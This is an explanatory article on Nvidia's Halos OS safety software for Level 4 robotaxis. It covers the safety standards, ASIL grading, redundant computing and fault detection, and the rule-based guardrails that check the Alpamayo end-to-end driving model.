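# Nvidia Halos OS and the safety of Level 4 autonomous vehicles

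## Level 4 driving, learned driving models and the safety standards

Halos OS, made by the American chip company Nvidia, is safety software for self-driving vehicles. It runs on the vehicle's own computers and combines a safety-certified operating system, middleware that links sensors and vehicle controls to the driving software, and a set of rule-based safety functions. Nvidia introduced it on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference, for vehicles that use Hyperion, the company's reference design of in-vehicle computers, sensors and networking (Nvidia, 2026). Many of these vehicles will be robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

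Neural networks now do much of the driving. A large network trained on recorded traffic can handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but engineers cannot inspect it to determine what it will do in a new situation. Halos OS addresses this problem by surrounding the network with conventional software whose behaviour engineers can specify and test. Nvidia lists four requirements for robotaxi safety: an operating system that an assessor can certify, safe and standard interfaces between hardware and software, AI that stays within verifiable limits, and large-scale validation before a car reaches public roads. The three layers in the vehicle (Halos Core, Halos SDK and Halos Applications) correspond to the first three requirements, and Halos Infra, which is in the cloud, corresponds to the fourth.

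In its March release, Nvidia describes the software as "production-ready", but notes in the small print that many of the products covered come "on a when-and-if-available basis". According to the release, Uber and Nvidia plan to run robotaxis in 28 cities by 2028, starting with Los Angeles and the San Francisco area by mid-2027. In October 2026, Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the Hyperion projects on show in Berlin was yet running as a full commercial service on public roads. Most of what outsiders can know about Halos OS therefore comes from design documents, certificates and simulation, much of it from Nvidia itself.

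### Level 2 and Level 4

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The most important distinction for safety is between Level 2 and Level 4, which differ in whether the human driver or the automated system has to respond when something goes wrong.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a person watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3 the person may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system drives without anyone having to watch, but only inside its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its developer designed it. If it cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable state, such as being stopped at the roadside. A Level 5 system would have no ODD limits.

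A car that drives smoothly may still be only Level 2. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Mercedes-Benz chief executive Ola Källenius described a drive through San Francisco and down into Silicon Valley in a car with software from Mercedes and Nvidia. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) quotes him as saying he drove "uninterrupted for more than an hour through pretty heavy traffic". He also called the car "a very sophisticated level two system", which is correct because the person at the wheel was the backup throughout that hour.

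Removing that person changes how the car must handle failures. According to Nvidia's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*, a Level 2 system must detect a failure and return control to the driver, whereas a Level 3 or Level 4 system must keep operating safely until it reaches a minimal risk condition. If the main computer fails while the car is in the middle lane of a motorway, a Level 2 system can sound an alarm and switch itself off. A Level 4 system must still sense its surroundings, plan, steer and brake for as long as it takes to find a gap, cross a lane and stop on the hard shoulder. The vehicle therefore needs enough spare computing, power, sensing and braking to keep working after the first fault. Engineers call the Level 2 behaviour fail-safe and the Level 4 behaviour fail-operational.

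Bad weather poses the same difficulty with no fault anywhere. Nvidia's safety report gives the example of sudden heavy rain that degrades the sensors: the system hands control to the driver, and comes to a safe stop if it detects significant danger. Only the stop is open to a robotaxi, which must also recognise for itself that the rain has carried it outside its ODD. (The report labels robotaxis Level 5. Nvidia's later documents put them at Level 4, which is the correct level for a service confined to certain cities and conditions.)

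### Modular stacks and end-to-end models

Until recently, most developers built driving software as a chain of separate modules. In the chain described in Nvidia's safety report, a perception module turns sensor data into a "world model" of the surroundings, a planning module finds and scores possible paths through it, and a control module converts the chosen path into commands to the vehicle. This software runs more than 20 neural networks at once, but it is still modular because engineers defined the boundaries between the parts and know what information crosses each one.

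Those boundaries are what make it possible to check the system piece by piece. An engineer can require the detector to find a pedestrian at 50 metres and compare its output with labelled images. The planner can have its own test, on a list of objects whose positions the engineer knows exactly. Then the results combine. Suppose that, per encounter with a pedestrian, detection fails at most once in 100,000 times, prediction of the pedestrian's movement twice and planning once. The chance that any of them fails is no greater than the sum:

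P(any part fails) ≤ P(detection fails) + P(prediction fails) + P(planning fails)

With these invented figures the limit is 4 in 100,000, whether or not the failures are independent. Three tests of manageable size therefore support a claim about the whole chain, provided that the parts together produce safe driving when each works correctly, and that each part's test resembles what that part receives on the road. A planner that works well on perfect object lists may do badly on a real detector's lists, in which objects flicker in and out.

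An end-to-end model has no such internal boundaries, because a single neural network turns sensor data into a planned path. Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models work this way. Version 1.5 takes driving video, a history of the car's own motion, navigation guidance and text prompts, and returns a path and a written reasoning trace, according to Nvidia's March release. The first Alpamayo model has 10 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A smaller one from October 2026, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2 billion and should run ten times a second on Nvidia's in-vehicle chip, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

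The network presumably represents the pedestrian somewhere between the video and the path, but it does so in patterns across thousands of numbers. No engineer assigned these patterns a meaning, and the next round of training may rearrange them. Engineers therefore have no identifiable component to which they can apply the requirement "find a pedestrian at 50 metres". They can still set requirements for the path, but when the path is wrong they cannot readily tell whether the network missed the pedestrian, mispredicted where the pedestrian was going or planned a poor path. Retraining to fix one behaviour can alter others, so the old test results do not automatically apply to the new version. Engineers can read the reasoning trace, but a sensible sentence about a pedestrian does not prove that the pedestrian determined the path.

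Nvidia acknowledged this when it launched Halos in March 2025. It quoted Marco Pavone, its lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, as saying that systems developed end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Compositional verification is the piece-by-piece method just described.

The alternative is to test the whole system at once, but this takes a daunting amount of driving. In the June 2026 technical brief *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues put the usual target at no more than one fatality in 10 million to 100 million hours of driving. A thousand cars driving day and night would need more than a year to cover the lower figure once, and more than eleven years to cover the higher. This is why the industry relies heavily on simulation.

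Halos OS adds another approach, pairing the model with software that is easier to verify. Nvidia describes the functions in the Halos Applications layer as deterministic and rule-based, "analyzed and designed to behave within defined bounds". If such software is simple enough to verify by traditional methods and can overrule the model, part of the safety claim can rest on it instead of the network. The size of that part depends on how much of the danger the software can detect without relying on the model.

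### What each safety standard covers

No single standard covers a vehicle of this kind. Nvidia's documents cite many, and five matter most. Between them, these five cover the reasons a robotaxi might, for example, fail to brake for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the argument that each of those reasons is unlikely.

ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a stray particle flipping a bit in the braking computer's memory or a programming error leaving a process hanging. Nvidia says that it applies the standard at every level, from the chips and circuit boards through the operating system and middleware to the driving application. Two standard techniques are failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from each part and works out the effects of its failure, and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to its causes.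 Both assume that engineers know the correct behaviour well enough to recognise a departure from it.

A vehicle can also miss a pedestrian when nothing has broken, for example when low sun shines into a working camera and the software, running as written, detects no one. ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It addresses shortcomings in what the system can do, as well as misuse that the developer could reasonably have foreseen. The goal is to make failures rare rather than to remove a defect. According to Nvidia's safety report, perception failures must be rare enough that the vehicle "rarely fails to detect a pedestrian in its path". Developers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the ones they find, and then have to argue that the ones they have not found are also rare. Many of the failures that people worry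 about in a learned driving model fall under SOTIF.

Or the pedestrian used a wheelchair, and the training data contained very few wheelchairs. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the two earlier standards to components that learn from data. It covers how developers specify what a model should do, choose and check its training data, measure its performance and monitor it after release. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full international standard. Nvidia's safety report still lists it as in development, which suggests that parts of the report are older than others.

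An attacker might also have forged a message to the brakes. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering over a vehicle's whole life, including threat analysis. It belongs with the safety standards because an attacker can defeat a design that handles random faults well. For example, two independent computers will seldom fail in the same second by accident, but someone who has found the same flaw in both can make them do so.

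UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, sets out what the overall safety argument, or safety case, for a vehicle without a human driver has to address. Topan and colleagues describe a safety case as a structured argument that the remaining risk has come down to an acceptable level, and as a "living document" that developers maintain for as long as the product is in use. UL 4600 leaves the design to the developer and sets no pass mark for performance on the road, so two companies could both follow it and produce cars of quite different quality.

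The standards overlap. The wheelchair case falls under ISO 21448 as much as ISO/PAS 8800, and a safety case has to draw on all the standards. Meeting one standard is also little evidence of meeting another. An operating system with the highest grade under ISO 26262 can run, without a fault, a driving model that does not recognise wheelchairs. Topan and colleagues write that for AI-based vehicles the traditional methods of functional safety are "necessary but no longer sufficient". Meeting any of these standards is also not permission to operate, which is a matter for regulators.

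### How a hazard gets its ASIL

Nvidia's material mentions "ASIL D" constantly. The letters stand for Automotive Safety Integrity Level, the grade of rigour that ISO 26262 demands, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Hazards that need no more than ordinary quality control get the mark QM, for "quality management". Engineers work out the grade for each hazard from three judgements:

- Severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
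- Exposure, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (high probability), which rates how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would do harm.
- Controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Take an unintended loss of braking in an ordinary car with a driver. At motorway speed the resulting crash can kill, so severity is S3. Exposure is easy to misread, because it does not measure how often brakes fail. It measures how often the car is in a position where losing them would matter, and driving at speed in traffic makes up well over a tenth of normal use, which gives E4. As for controllability, the standard's guidance uses C3 where fewer than nine drivers in ten could avoid the harm, and few drivers could do much without brakes. S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D. For hazards of severity S3, the standard assigns the grades as follows:

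| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

When all three classes are 1 or higher, adding their numbers gives the grade. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. If the car kept an independent second brake that most drivers could use in time, controllability would improve to C2 and the grade would fall to C. On a shuttle that never exceeds walking pace, where a collision would probably cause only light injuries (S1), the same loss of braking would be graded B.

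Level 4 changes the third judgement, controllability, because it depends on the timely reactions of the people involved, and nobody in a robotaxi can press a brake pedal. A pedestrian might jump clear, but a developer can hardly count on it. Hazards rated low because any driver could deal with them therefore tend to be rated higher. For example, a fault rated S3, E4 and C1 is ASIL B with a driver, but becomes ASIL D when its controllability rating changes from C1 to C3.

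An ASIL grade belongs to a safety goal, such as "the vehicle shall not lose braking unintentionally", and the parts that carry out the goal inherit it. An operating system has no severity or exposure of its own until someone installs it in a vehicle. When Nvidia states that Halos Core complies with ASIL D, it is claiming that the system's development and fault handling suit it for goals of that grade, under certain assumptions about its use. The vehicle maker has to confirm that those assumptions hold in the actual car.

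### Product names from 2025 to 2026

Nvidia has changed its product names several times since early 2025, and older certificates use names that newer announcements have dropped.

Nvidia introduced the name Halos in March 2025 for a safety programme covering chips, software, tools and services. The operating system within it was still called DriveOS. At CES on 5 January 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang referred to a "Halos Safety OS", which Constellation Research lists as one part of the full driving stack, alongside Alpamayo, classical driving tools and a "policy and safety evaluator". Nvidia shortened the name to Halos OS in its release of 16 March, which described a three-layer architecture built on DriveOS.

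Nvidia (2026) was still using the name DriveOS on 1 June, in a release that called Halos OS "the software foundation of Halos". Later that month, a company blog post introduced Halos Core as "the next generation" of DriveOS, while Nvidia's developer page is titled "Halos Core (formerly DriveOS)". If Halos Core is the same software under a new name, a certificate for DriveOS 6.0 would carry over, but a new generation might need a fresh assessment. The developer page is consistent with both readings, since it describes Halos Core as building on the DriveOS 6.0 foundation.

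Nvidia's driving software was still called DRIVE AV in June 2026. By GTC Berlin in October, the Alpamayo Stack had replaced it in the line-up. The stack is separate from Halos OS and Hyperion, and Volvo Cars is adopting all three, according to 凤凰网. Other carmakers use the Hyperion hardware with driving software from other companies. Nissan's Level 4 programme on Hyperion uses software from the British company Wayve, and VinFast's uses software from Autobrains. A finding about Alpamayo therefore does not apply to every Hyperion vehicle.

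"Halos OS" also has a looser use. Topan and colleagues credit more than 330 research papers and 1,000 patents to work "within NVIDIA Halos OS". Here the name must mean the whole Halos programme, because Nvidia was already counting over 1,000 patent filings in March 2025, a year before it introduced Halos OS.

The evaluation framework's name is the hardest to establish. The framework is the method and tools for gathering evidence that a vehicle is safe, and in June 2026 it was called the Halos Safety Evaluation Framework (SEF). In October Nvidia presented Halos SAFE, which Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* spells out as "A Safety Assurance Framework for Evaluation" without mentioning SEF. Potter calls SAFE a new part of Halos, and 凤凰网 also calls it a new framework. 钛媒体's *五一视界加入英伟达Halos SAFE生态，推进仿真与安全验证协同*, a short item in the Chinese technology press, calls it "newly upgraded"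 (新升级), which implies that something preceded it.

SAFE is best understood as an extension of SEF under a new name, though this is an inference from their contents, since Nvidia's own description of SAFE does not state the connection. SEF already combined simulation, tests on real vehicle hardware, road driving and monitoring of the fleet after release. It tied each result to a specific requirement and ran from Level 2 driver assistance to Level 4 robotaxis. The October accounts of SAFE describe the same ingredients and range, but add outside participation. dSPACE, IVEX and the German testing company TÜV Rheinland worked with Nvidia on the evaluation workflows, and a wider group includes Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and Jaguar Land Rover. This is consistent with the June brief, in which Topan and colleagues invited partners to help turn SEF into a complete solution. The similarities do not establish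 that every procedure in the June brief survived into the October version.

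## How the operating system and hardware detect and contain faults

If a robotaxi's main computer fails in the middle lane of a motorway, the car still has to reach the hard shoulder, because nobody on board can take over. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared from 100 km/h, it needs 14 seconds and about 190 metres to stop. Including the time to find a gap and cross a lane, the manoeuvre might take 30 seconds, and the car has to complete it with whatever hardware still works.

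### Two computers in one car

Hyperion therefore duplicates the main computer. The current version, Hyperion 10, has two Thor chips on a single board. Thor is a system-on-a-chip, which combines general-purpose processor cores, a graphics processor (GPU) that runs the neural networks, and the circuits that connect them to memory and sensors. According to Nvidia's specification, each chip can perform up to 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The sensors are 14 cameras, nine radars, one lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), 12 ultrasonic sensors, four interior cameras and an exterior microphone array. The older Hyperion 8 also has two computers, but Nvidia specifies it only up to Level 3, so a second computer alone does not make a platform suitable for Level 4.

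Sensor redundancy comes mainly from using different kinds of sensors. The car has only one lidar, so if it fails, the car must rely on cameras and radar, which have different weaknesses. For example, low sun can blind several cameras at once without affecting the radar.

How much safety the second computer adds depends on what it shares with the first. A rough formula for the rate at which a car loses both is:

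rate of losing both ≈ λ × λt + βλ

Here λ is the failure rate of one computer, t is the time needed to stop, and β is the share of failures that disable both computers together. With an invented failure rate of once in 100,000 hours and a 30-second stop, the first term, in which the second computer happens to fail during the stop, is less than once in a trillion hours. But if one failure in 100 disables both computers, the second term is once in 10 million hours. That alone reaches the looser end of the usual target for fatal crashes that Topan and colleagues gave, although not every such failure would kill someone.

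Two chips on one board could share a power feed, a cooling plate or a damaged connector, and a software error could affect both if they run the same program. Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* advertises redundant computers and sensors, but that redundancy does not determine β, which depends on the board, housing and wiring as built. Several companies will build these parts. Nvidia says Astemo, Aumovio, Bosch, Magna, Quanta and ZF are all making control units based on Hyperion.

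The vehicle maker has to supply the rest. Nvidia describes Hyperion as a "sensor and compute platform", and the engineering firm Spyrosoft writes of a "defined integration boundary" between it and the host vehicle. The brakes, the steering and the main power supply are on the vehicle's side of that boundary. What they need follows from the 30-second stop:

- Power must come from two supplies, separated so that a short circuit in one cannot drain the other. Each must be able to run a computer, enough sensors, and the brakes and steering.
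- Braking needs a second electronically controlled channel. In an ordinary car the driver's foot is the backup when the electronics fail.
- Steering needs a second motor, or a second set of windings and electronics in the same motor, for the same reason.

These requirements are inferred from the task, not taken from a list published by Nvidia. If the maker omits one of them, the car may be unable to reach the hard shoulder even with two working computers.

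### The hypervisor and its partitions

A second computer can take over only after the first one's failure has been detected. A majority vote could identify the faulty computer if there were three, but with only two, each needs reliable ways to detect its own faults. Halos Core, the operating-system layer, contains much of the software for this and also limits how far a fault can spread within one chip.

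The operating system's lowest layer is a hypervisor, a program that divides a chip among several virtual machines, each of which can run its own operating system. Nvidia's *Service Architecture* describes two kinds of partitioning. Space partitioning controls which memory each virtual machine can reach, so a faulty program in one cannot overwrite another's data. Time partitioning controls when each virtual machine runs, so a program stuck in a loop uses up only its own virtual machine's share of processor time. Virtual machines that need the same GPU or storage device share it through a server. A system manager can halt, shut down or restart a single virtual machine.

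Nvidia says the hypervisor isolates safety-critical functions "so failures can't reach vehicle controls". This is plausible for failures that spread through memory or by overusing the processor, such as a crash in the entertainment system, but it is too strong as a general claim. A driving program with permission to steer can send a wrong steering command through the proper channel, and the hypervisor will deliver it. Partitions also can't protect against a fault in something that all the virtual machines share, including the hypervisor itself. Nvidia limits the danger from shared faults by running as little software as possible in the processor's privileged mode.

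According to a feature list from Nvidia (2025), version 7.0 of DriveOS, as Halos Core was then called, no longer needs a processor core to itself. The virtual machines use all the cores and give up cycles to DriveOS services as required. This frees computing power for driving, but the timing of those services presumably now depends on the virtual machines as well, which makes it harder to show that a service always runs on time.

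### QNX, Linux and the certified libraries

Applications on Halos Core run under either Linux or QNX, a commercial real-time operating system from BlackBerry. An Nvidia migration guide (2025) lists safety-related builds for QNX only. It labels every Linux build "non-safety-related", even the one called "Linux with safety extensions". Those extensions include chip self-tests, memory error correction and error reporting, according to Nvidia's *Safety Extensions for NSR* (2025), so that build can contain many of the same checks as the safety-related QNX builds.

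Much of the public documentation covers Linux releases for developers, whose limits may not apply to the production system. For example, Nvidia's *Open Items* (2025) states that Linux release 7.0.3 does not support memory error handling, and Nvidia's *Virtualization Concepts*, from a Linux guide, allows only one guest operating system at a time. Neither statement establishes what the QNX safety build can do. Nvidia tracks the Linux and QNX safety builds separately, and its *Document Version History* (2024, updated since) marks dozens of changes as documented only for the safety-related builds.

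Halos Core also includes what Nvidia calls safety-certified support for CUDA and TensorRT. CUDA is Nvidia's system for running general programs on a GPU. TensorRT converts a trained neural network into an efficient GPU program, for instance by merging steps and using less precise numbers. This support matters because an ordinary safety-certified operating system covers the CPU cores, while a driving model does most of its arithmetic on the GPU. A mistake in the conversion could change the model's output without causing a crash. Certified libraries reduce the risk that the GPU computes something other than the intended network, but they do not correct errors in the network itself.

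Nvidia describes a third library, TensorRT Edge-LLM, differently. It says Halos Core "provides" this open-source framework for running large language models in the vehicle, but does not call it "safety-certified". That could matter for a driving model that writes out its reasoning, since such frameworks generate text.

### From the chip to the microcontroller

Thor has a separate section for handling faults, called the functional safety island. Nvidia's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes the version in the older Orin chip, which has independent power rails and four pairs of processor cores. The two cores in each pair work in lockstep, executing the same instructions while a circuit compares the results. A mismatch reveals a fault in one of them. The island can monitor the rest of the chip for errors without depending on the processors it monitors.

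Errors reach the island in two ways. Hardware checks signal it directly, and software on the main processor can report a problem through a library call that carries an error code and the identity of the reporting program. Carmakers can define codes of their own. According to Nvidia's *Use Cases*, the default response depends on the kind of error:

| Error | Safety island's error handler | Error pin to the microcontroller |
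|---|---|---|
| Hardware error, corrected | receives a report | stays unchanged |
| Hardware error, not corrected | receives a report | signals an error |
| Error detected by software | receives a report | signals an error |

The microcontroller is a small processor outside Thor that runs its own software and can start the switch to a backup. It is connected to the island by an error pin and a data link. The error pin is a single wire that the microcontroller checks every millisecond, according to Nvidia's *MCU_FOH Integration Steps*. The signal on this wire keeps alternating while Thor is healthy, so the microcontroller can detect a dead chip or a broken wire when the signal stops. The microcontroller and the island also exchange packets over the data link every 10 milliseconds. The packets carry check data that reveals corruption, and a critical report includes the error code, its source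 and the time of detection.

Nvidia's *Demonstration of Error Reporting Functionality* describes a test in which the report of an artificial error took 113 microseconds to get from the main processor to the island's error handler. Adding the longest waits for the pin and the data link brings the total to about 11 milliseconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 30 centimetres. This total excludes processing time and anything that happens after the microcontroller receives the report.

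In *Thor*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that a Thor machine no longer started properly and had a dark display. The microcontroller had logged error code 3 from its own failover software, which in Nvidia's list of codes means that a packet from the safety island failed its check. The microcontroller had therefore detected that something was wrong with the main chip, but this was a development machine on a desk, so the case is little evidence of the rate of missed or false alarms in cars.

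Some details are the carmaker's responsibility. Nvidia supplies placeholder source files for the island's error handler, which suggests that the customer writes at least part of the response to errors. Nvidia's *Safety Framework and Error Reporting* also warns that, for two types of storage, the Linux error-reporting system holds only one error at a time. If a critical error occurs while a minor one is being reported, the critical one may be lost. Nvidia suggests treating every error from these devices as if it were the most serious.

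### Halos SDK

Halos SDK is the middleware above the operating system. Its sensor abstraction layer converts data from different sensors into a standard form, so a carmaker can replace a radar without rewriting the programs that use it. A vehicle abstraction layer does the same for commands to the vehicle. Both layers save engineering work and reduce opportunities for mistakes, but they cannot guarantee that a new sensor is equivalent to the old one. A replacement camera still has to be tested, because it may deliver images in the right format but render a pedestrian in the dark differently from the camera whose images trained the model.

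The SDK's deterministic scheduler runs tasks with predictable timing. If a model must produce a path every 100 milliseconds and usually takes 70, a single run of 130 milliseconds leaves the car following an old plan. Because the schedule is fixed, software can treat the missed deadline itself as a fault.

Zero-copy communication helps to meet those deadlines by letting the receiving program read data where the sender put it, without making the usual copy. The saving is large for camera images. If each of 14 cameras produced thirty 16-megabyte frames a second, a single extra copy of each frame would mean writing 6.7 gigabytes every second. The drawback is that several programs share the same memory, so they need strict rules about which program may write to it and when. Otherwise, one program may read an image that another is still changing.

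The other two parts are an error-handling framework and a data recorder. The framework presumably gives applications a common way to report faults such as a missed deadline, and the operating system supplies some of the checks. According to its feature list, for example, DriveOS 7.0 can detect frozen or delayed camera frames. A frozen image looks normal, so a model that receives one may plan a path along a road that is no longer empty. The recorder stores driving scenarios, which engineers and investigators need to work out whether a sensor, the model or the hardware was at fault in an accident.

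### A memory error, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi is on the motorway when a stray particle disturbs the memory of its first Thor chip, which holds the driving model's parameters. Even one altered bit can be serious, since changing the top exponent bit in the common 32-bit number format turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Nvidia's documents support the first three steps below, while the last three are partly or wholly inferred.

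1. Detection. The memory hardware uses check bits to correct a single wrong bit and to detect two. Had only one bit changed, the hardware would have repaired it and the car would have driven on. Thor's safety island can also scan the memory in the background, which helps to clear single errors before a second one joins them. In this case two bits of the same piece of data are wrong, so the hardware detects the error but cannot repair it.
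2. Reporting. The error reaches the safety island, which signals it on the error pin and can send a critical report over the data link.
3. Alarm. Within milliseconds the microcontroller's failover software receives the signal and tells its error handler to start the switch to the backup.
4. Isolation (partly inferred). An uncorrected memory error triggers a hard reset of Thor, and DriveOS can take the damaged page of memory out of use. The reset stops every virtual machine on the chip, including those that had nothing to do with the error. Meanwhile the brakes and steering must ignore any command that the first chip computed from the damaged data. How they do so is a matter for the vehicle's design.
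5. Takeover (inferred). The second Thor chip starts to control the car. If it has been running its own driving software all along, it can supply a path within about a tenth of a second, or 3 metres of travel. If it first has to load a model, that could take several seconds, and the car covers 28 metres in each of them.
6. Stop (inferred). The second computer looks for a gap, crosses to the hard shoulder and brakes to a standstill. It needs working power, brakes and steering for the whole manoeuvre.

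To take over, the second computer also needs its own connection to every sensor it requires for the stop. DriveOS 7.0 can stream camera images from one Thor chip to another, but if a camera is connected only to the first chip, the second chip loses that camera's images when the first resets. The second computer does not need to restart when the first one returns, because DriveOS can re-establish the link between them while the second chip keeps running.

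A hypervisor cannot replace a second computer. If a carmaker ran the driving model and the rule-based software in separate virtual machines on the same chip, a memory error that forced a hard reset would stop both.

### What is available and what is only announced

Nvidia launched Halos OS as "production-ready". Two days later, *NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion Gathers Momentum* (2026), an analysis by the research firm TechInsights, more cautiously described the software in its title as moving "toward production". The published status varies among the software's parts.

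| Component | Published status |
|---|---|
| Halos Core | Members of a developer programme can download it, according to Nvidia |
| QNX safety builds | Nvidia lists them for DriveOS 6 and 7, and the published certificate covers 6.0 |
| Linux for safety-related use | Nvidia (2025) called it a "future offering" in May 2025 |
| Halos SDK | Nvidia has announced it and described its functions; the older DriveWorks middleware is available for download |
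| Hyperion 10 | Nvidia calls it production-ready, and suppliers are building control units |

The newest public Linux version, DriveOS 7.2.5, is a pre-release "not intended for production", according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to it. Developers may also have less access than carmakers. In another forum thread, *Does Drive AGX Thor supports user-programmable R-Cores*, Nvidia staff said that users of the Thor developer kit cannot program the R-cores, and recommended QNX for safety work.

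The takeover depends on support for two Thor chips, and public documents do not show whether that support is fully available yet. In August 2025 Nvidia listed firmware for the microcontroller that could manage two Thor chips. But Nvidia's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes*, updated in 2026, still lists support for boards with two Thor chips as planned for the safety island's software, along with the ability to restart a single virtual machine. Carmakers may already have versions with these functions.

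DriveWorks already contained a sensor abstraction layer, a data recorder and connections to the vehicle, as Nvidia described it in 2025, so Halos SDK probably builds on it. The SDK is also hard to describe precisely, because Nvidia has been removing parts of DriveWorks. Nvidia staff confirmed in *Drive OS 7 CGF support + Camera support* that release 7.0.3 had dropped the Compute Graph Framework, a DriveWorks component, and said the aim was to make DriveWorks easier to use in production. A robot version of Halos Core, for Nvidia's industrial IGX computers, is in early access with Linux alone or Linux plus QNX, according to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026), but this is not evidence of when the car version will be released.

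### What 22,000 monitors can and cannot detect

Nvidia advertises "22,000+ platform safety monitors" in its May 2025 overview of Halos but does not define the term. The figure is hard to reconcile with the "hundreds of built-in safety mechanisms" that Nvidia had attributed to the chip two months earlier.

The larger figure most likely counts individual checks. One mechanism, such as error detection in memory, can appear in many places on a chip, each with its own error signal. Nvidia's configuration guide supports this reading, since a single error code can stand for several signals from a circuit called an error collator, and customers can disable those signals individually. The count may also include software. Nvidia uses the term "platform safety monitor" for a small program that checks whether a temperature sensor is working. Nvidia later withdrew this program because another part of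 the system already did the same job, so a count from May 2025 could have included both.

The number of checks is a poor measure of safety, whatever it includes. Thousands of checks on one block of memory would not detect a fault in the clock that drives the processor. A more useful figure would be the share of dangerous hardware faults that the checks detect.

Even perfect detection of hardware faults would not catch a driving model's mistakes. A model that does not recognise wheelchairs, for example, may plan a path through a person using one. The platform's monitors would not raise an alarm, because the memory and GPU are working correctly and the path arrives on time, in the right format, from a program that has permission to steer. If the second Thor chip runs the same model on the same images, it will produce the same path. Detecting this error takes software that compares the path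 with a separate estimate of what is on the road.

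## How the rule-based software checks the driving model

Halos Applications, the top layer of Halos OS in the vehicle, contains software for this comparison. Nvidia lists two main parts. One is "world model perception", which presumably means an explicit map of the objects, lanes and free space around the car. The other is a set of active safety functions: automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning, blind spot monitoring and collision warning. Apart from the braking, these functions mostly alert a driver, which a robotaxi doesn't have. Their detection software could still be useful, since software that recognises when a car is drifting out of its lane can also reject a path that would make it do so.

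### Two driving stacks in one car

A warning system cannot drive the car, so Nvidia pairs the learned model with a second set of driving software. Nvidia says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end stack handles "core driving" while a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. Nvidia also calls the classical stack a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". Because this rule-based stack has its own perception and planning, it can check the model's path and supply a different one.

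The term "rule-based" describes the decisions of Nvidia's modular driving software better than its perception, which also relies on neural networks because handwritten rules are poor at recognising pedestrians in camera images. A rule such as "brake if a pedestrian is in the planned path" is deterministic, so the same list of objects always produces the same decision. But if the detector leaves the pedestrian off the list, the rule won't trigger braking. Engineers can at least test the detector and the rule separately.

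The CLA is a Level 2 car, so experience with the two stacks in customers' cars comes from trips where a driver is also watching the road.

### How the car chooses between two plans

Public accounts of how the software chooses between the stacks differ. A product brief that Nvidia published in May 2025 includes a flow diagram. The following reconstruction rests on the diagram's labels, and the order of the steps is partly inferred:

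1. Sensor data and navigation instructions go to both the end-to-end model and the modular stack.
2. The end-to-end model proposes a plan. The software also produces signals of "anomalies and uncertainty", for example when a scene is unlike the training data.
3. Safety guardrails examine the plan, presumably by comparing it with what the modular stack has perceived.
4. The control software receives either a "validated E2E plan" or a "fallback plan", presumably from the modular stack.

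Jensen Huang described the choice differently in his January 2026 CES keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). He said of Alpamayo that "nobody knows until you drive it forever that it's going to be perfectly safe", so Nvidia spent six or seven years building a second, "fully traceable" stack. He said the two stacks "are mirroring each other" and a "policy and safety evaluator" decides which one drives. In his account, Alpamayo drives when confidence is high that it can handle the situation safely. Otherwise the car goes back to the classical stack, which he called "a simpler, safer guardrail system".

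VideoToBlog's *Navigating San Francisco* describes another version, in which both stacks propose paths and a final module picks the one that best satisfies safety and comfort constraints. This is weak evidence because the article is a machine-written summary of an Nvidia video.

The choice of check matters most when the model is confidently wrong. The software could measure confidence by sampling six paths from the model for the same scene, though Nvidia has not said that it uses this method. If three paths brake and three carry on, the disagreement is a useful warning. But if the model has missed a pedestrian, all six may carry on, and the model will appear certain. An evaluator that relied on confidence alone would let the model drive. Guardrails that compare the path with separate perception could still reject the path. So could a module that scores both plans, provided that comfort can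 never outweigh a collision in the score.

Huang was speaking to a general audience, and the real evaluator may combine several of these tests. The 2025 diagram shows both uncertainty signals and guardrails. Nvidia's more recent wording is less specific. The company says it pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks" but doesn't explain what they are independent of.

### Alpamayo's inputs and outputs

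Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page from August, describes the open Alpamayo models. Versions 1 and 1.5 take in video, the car's recent motion and optional text. The video normally comes from two forward-facing cameras and two side cameras, with four frames from each over the last 0.4 seconds. The models plan a path of 64 points a tenth of a second apart, which covers the next 6.4 seconds, or about 89 metres at 50 km/h. Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters, covers the full circle around the car. It can also answer questions about the scene and mark the objects its answers refer to.

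The listed inputs for these models do not include radar or lidar, although Hyperion has both. If the rule-based stack uses them, it has information that the models lack.

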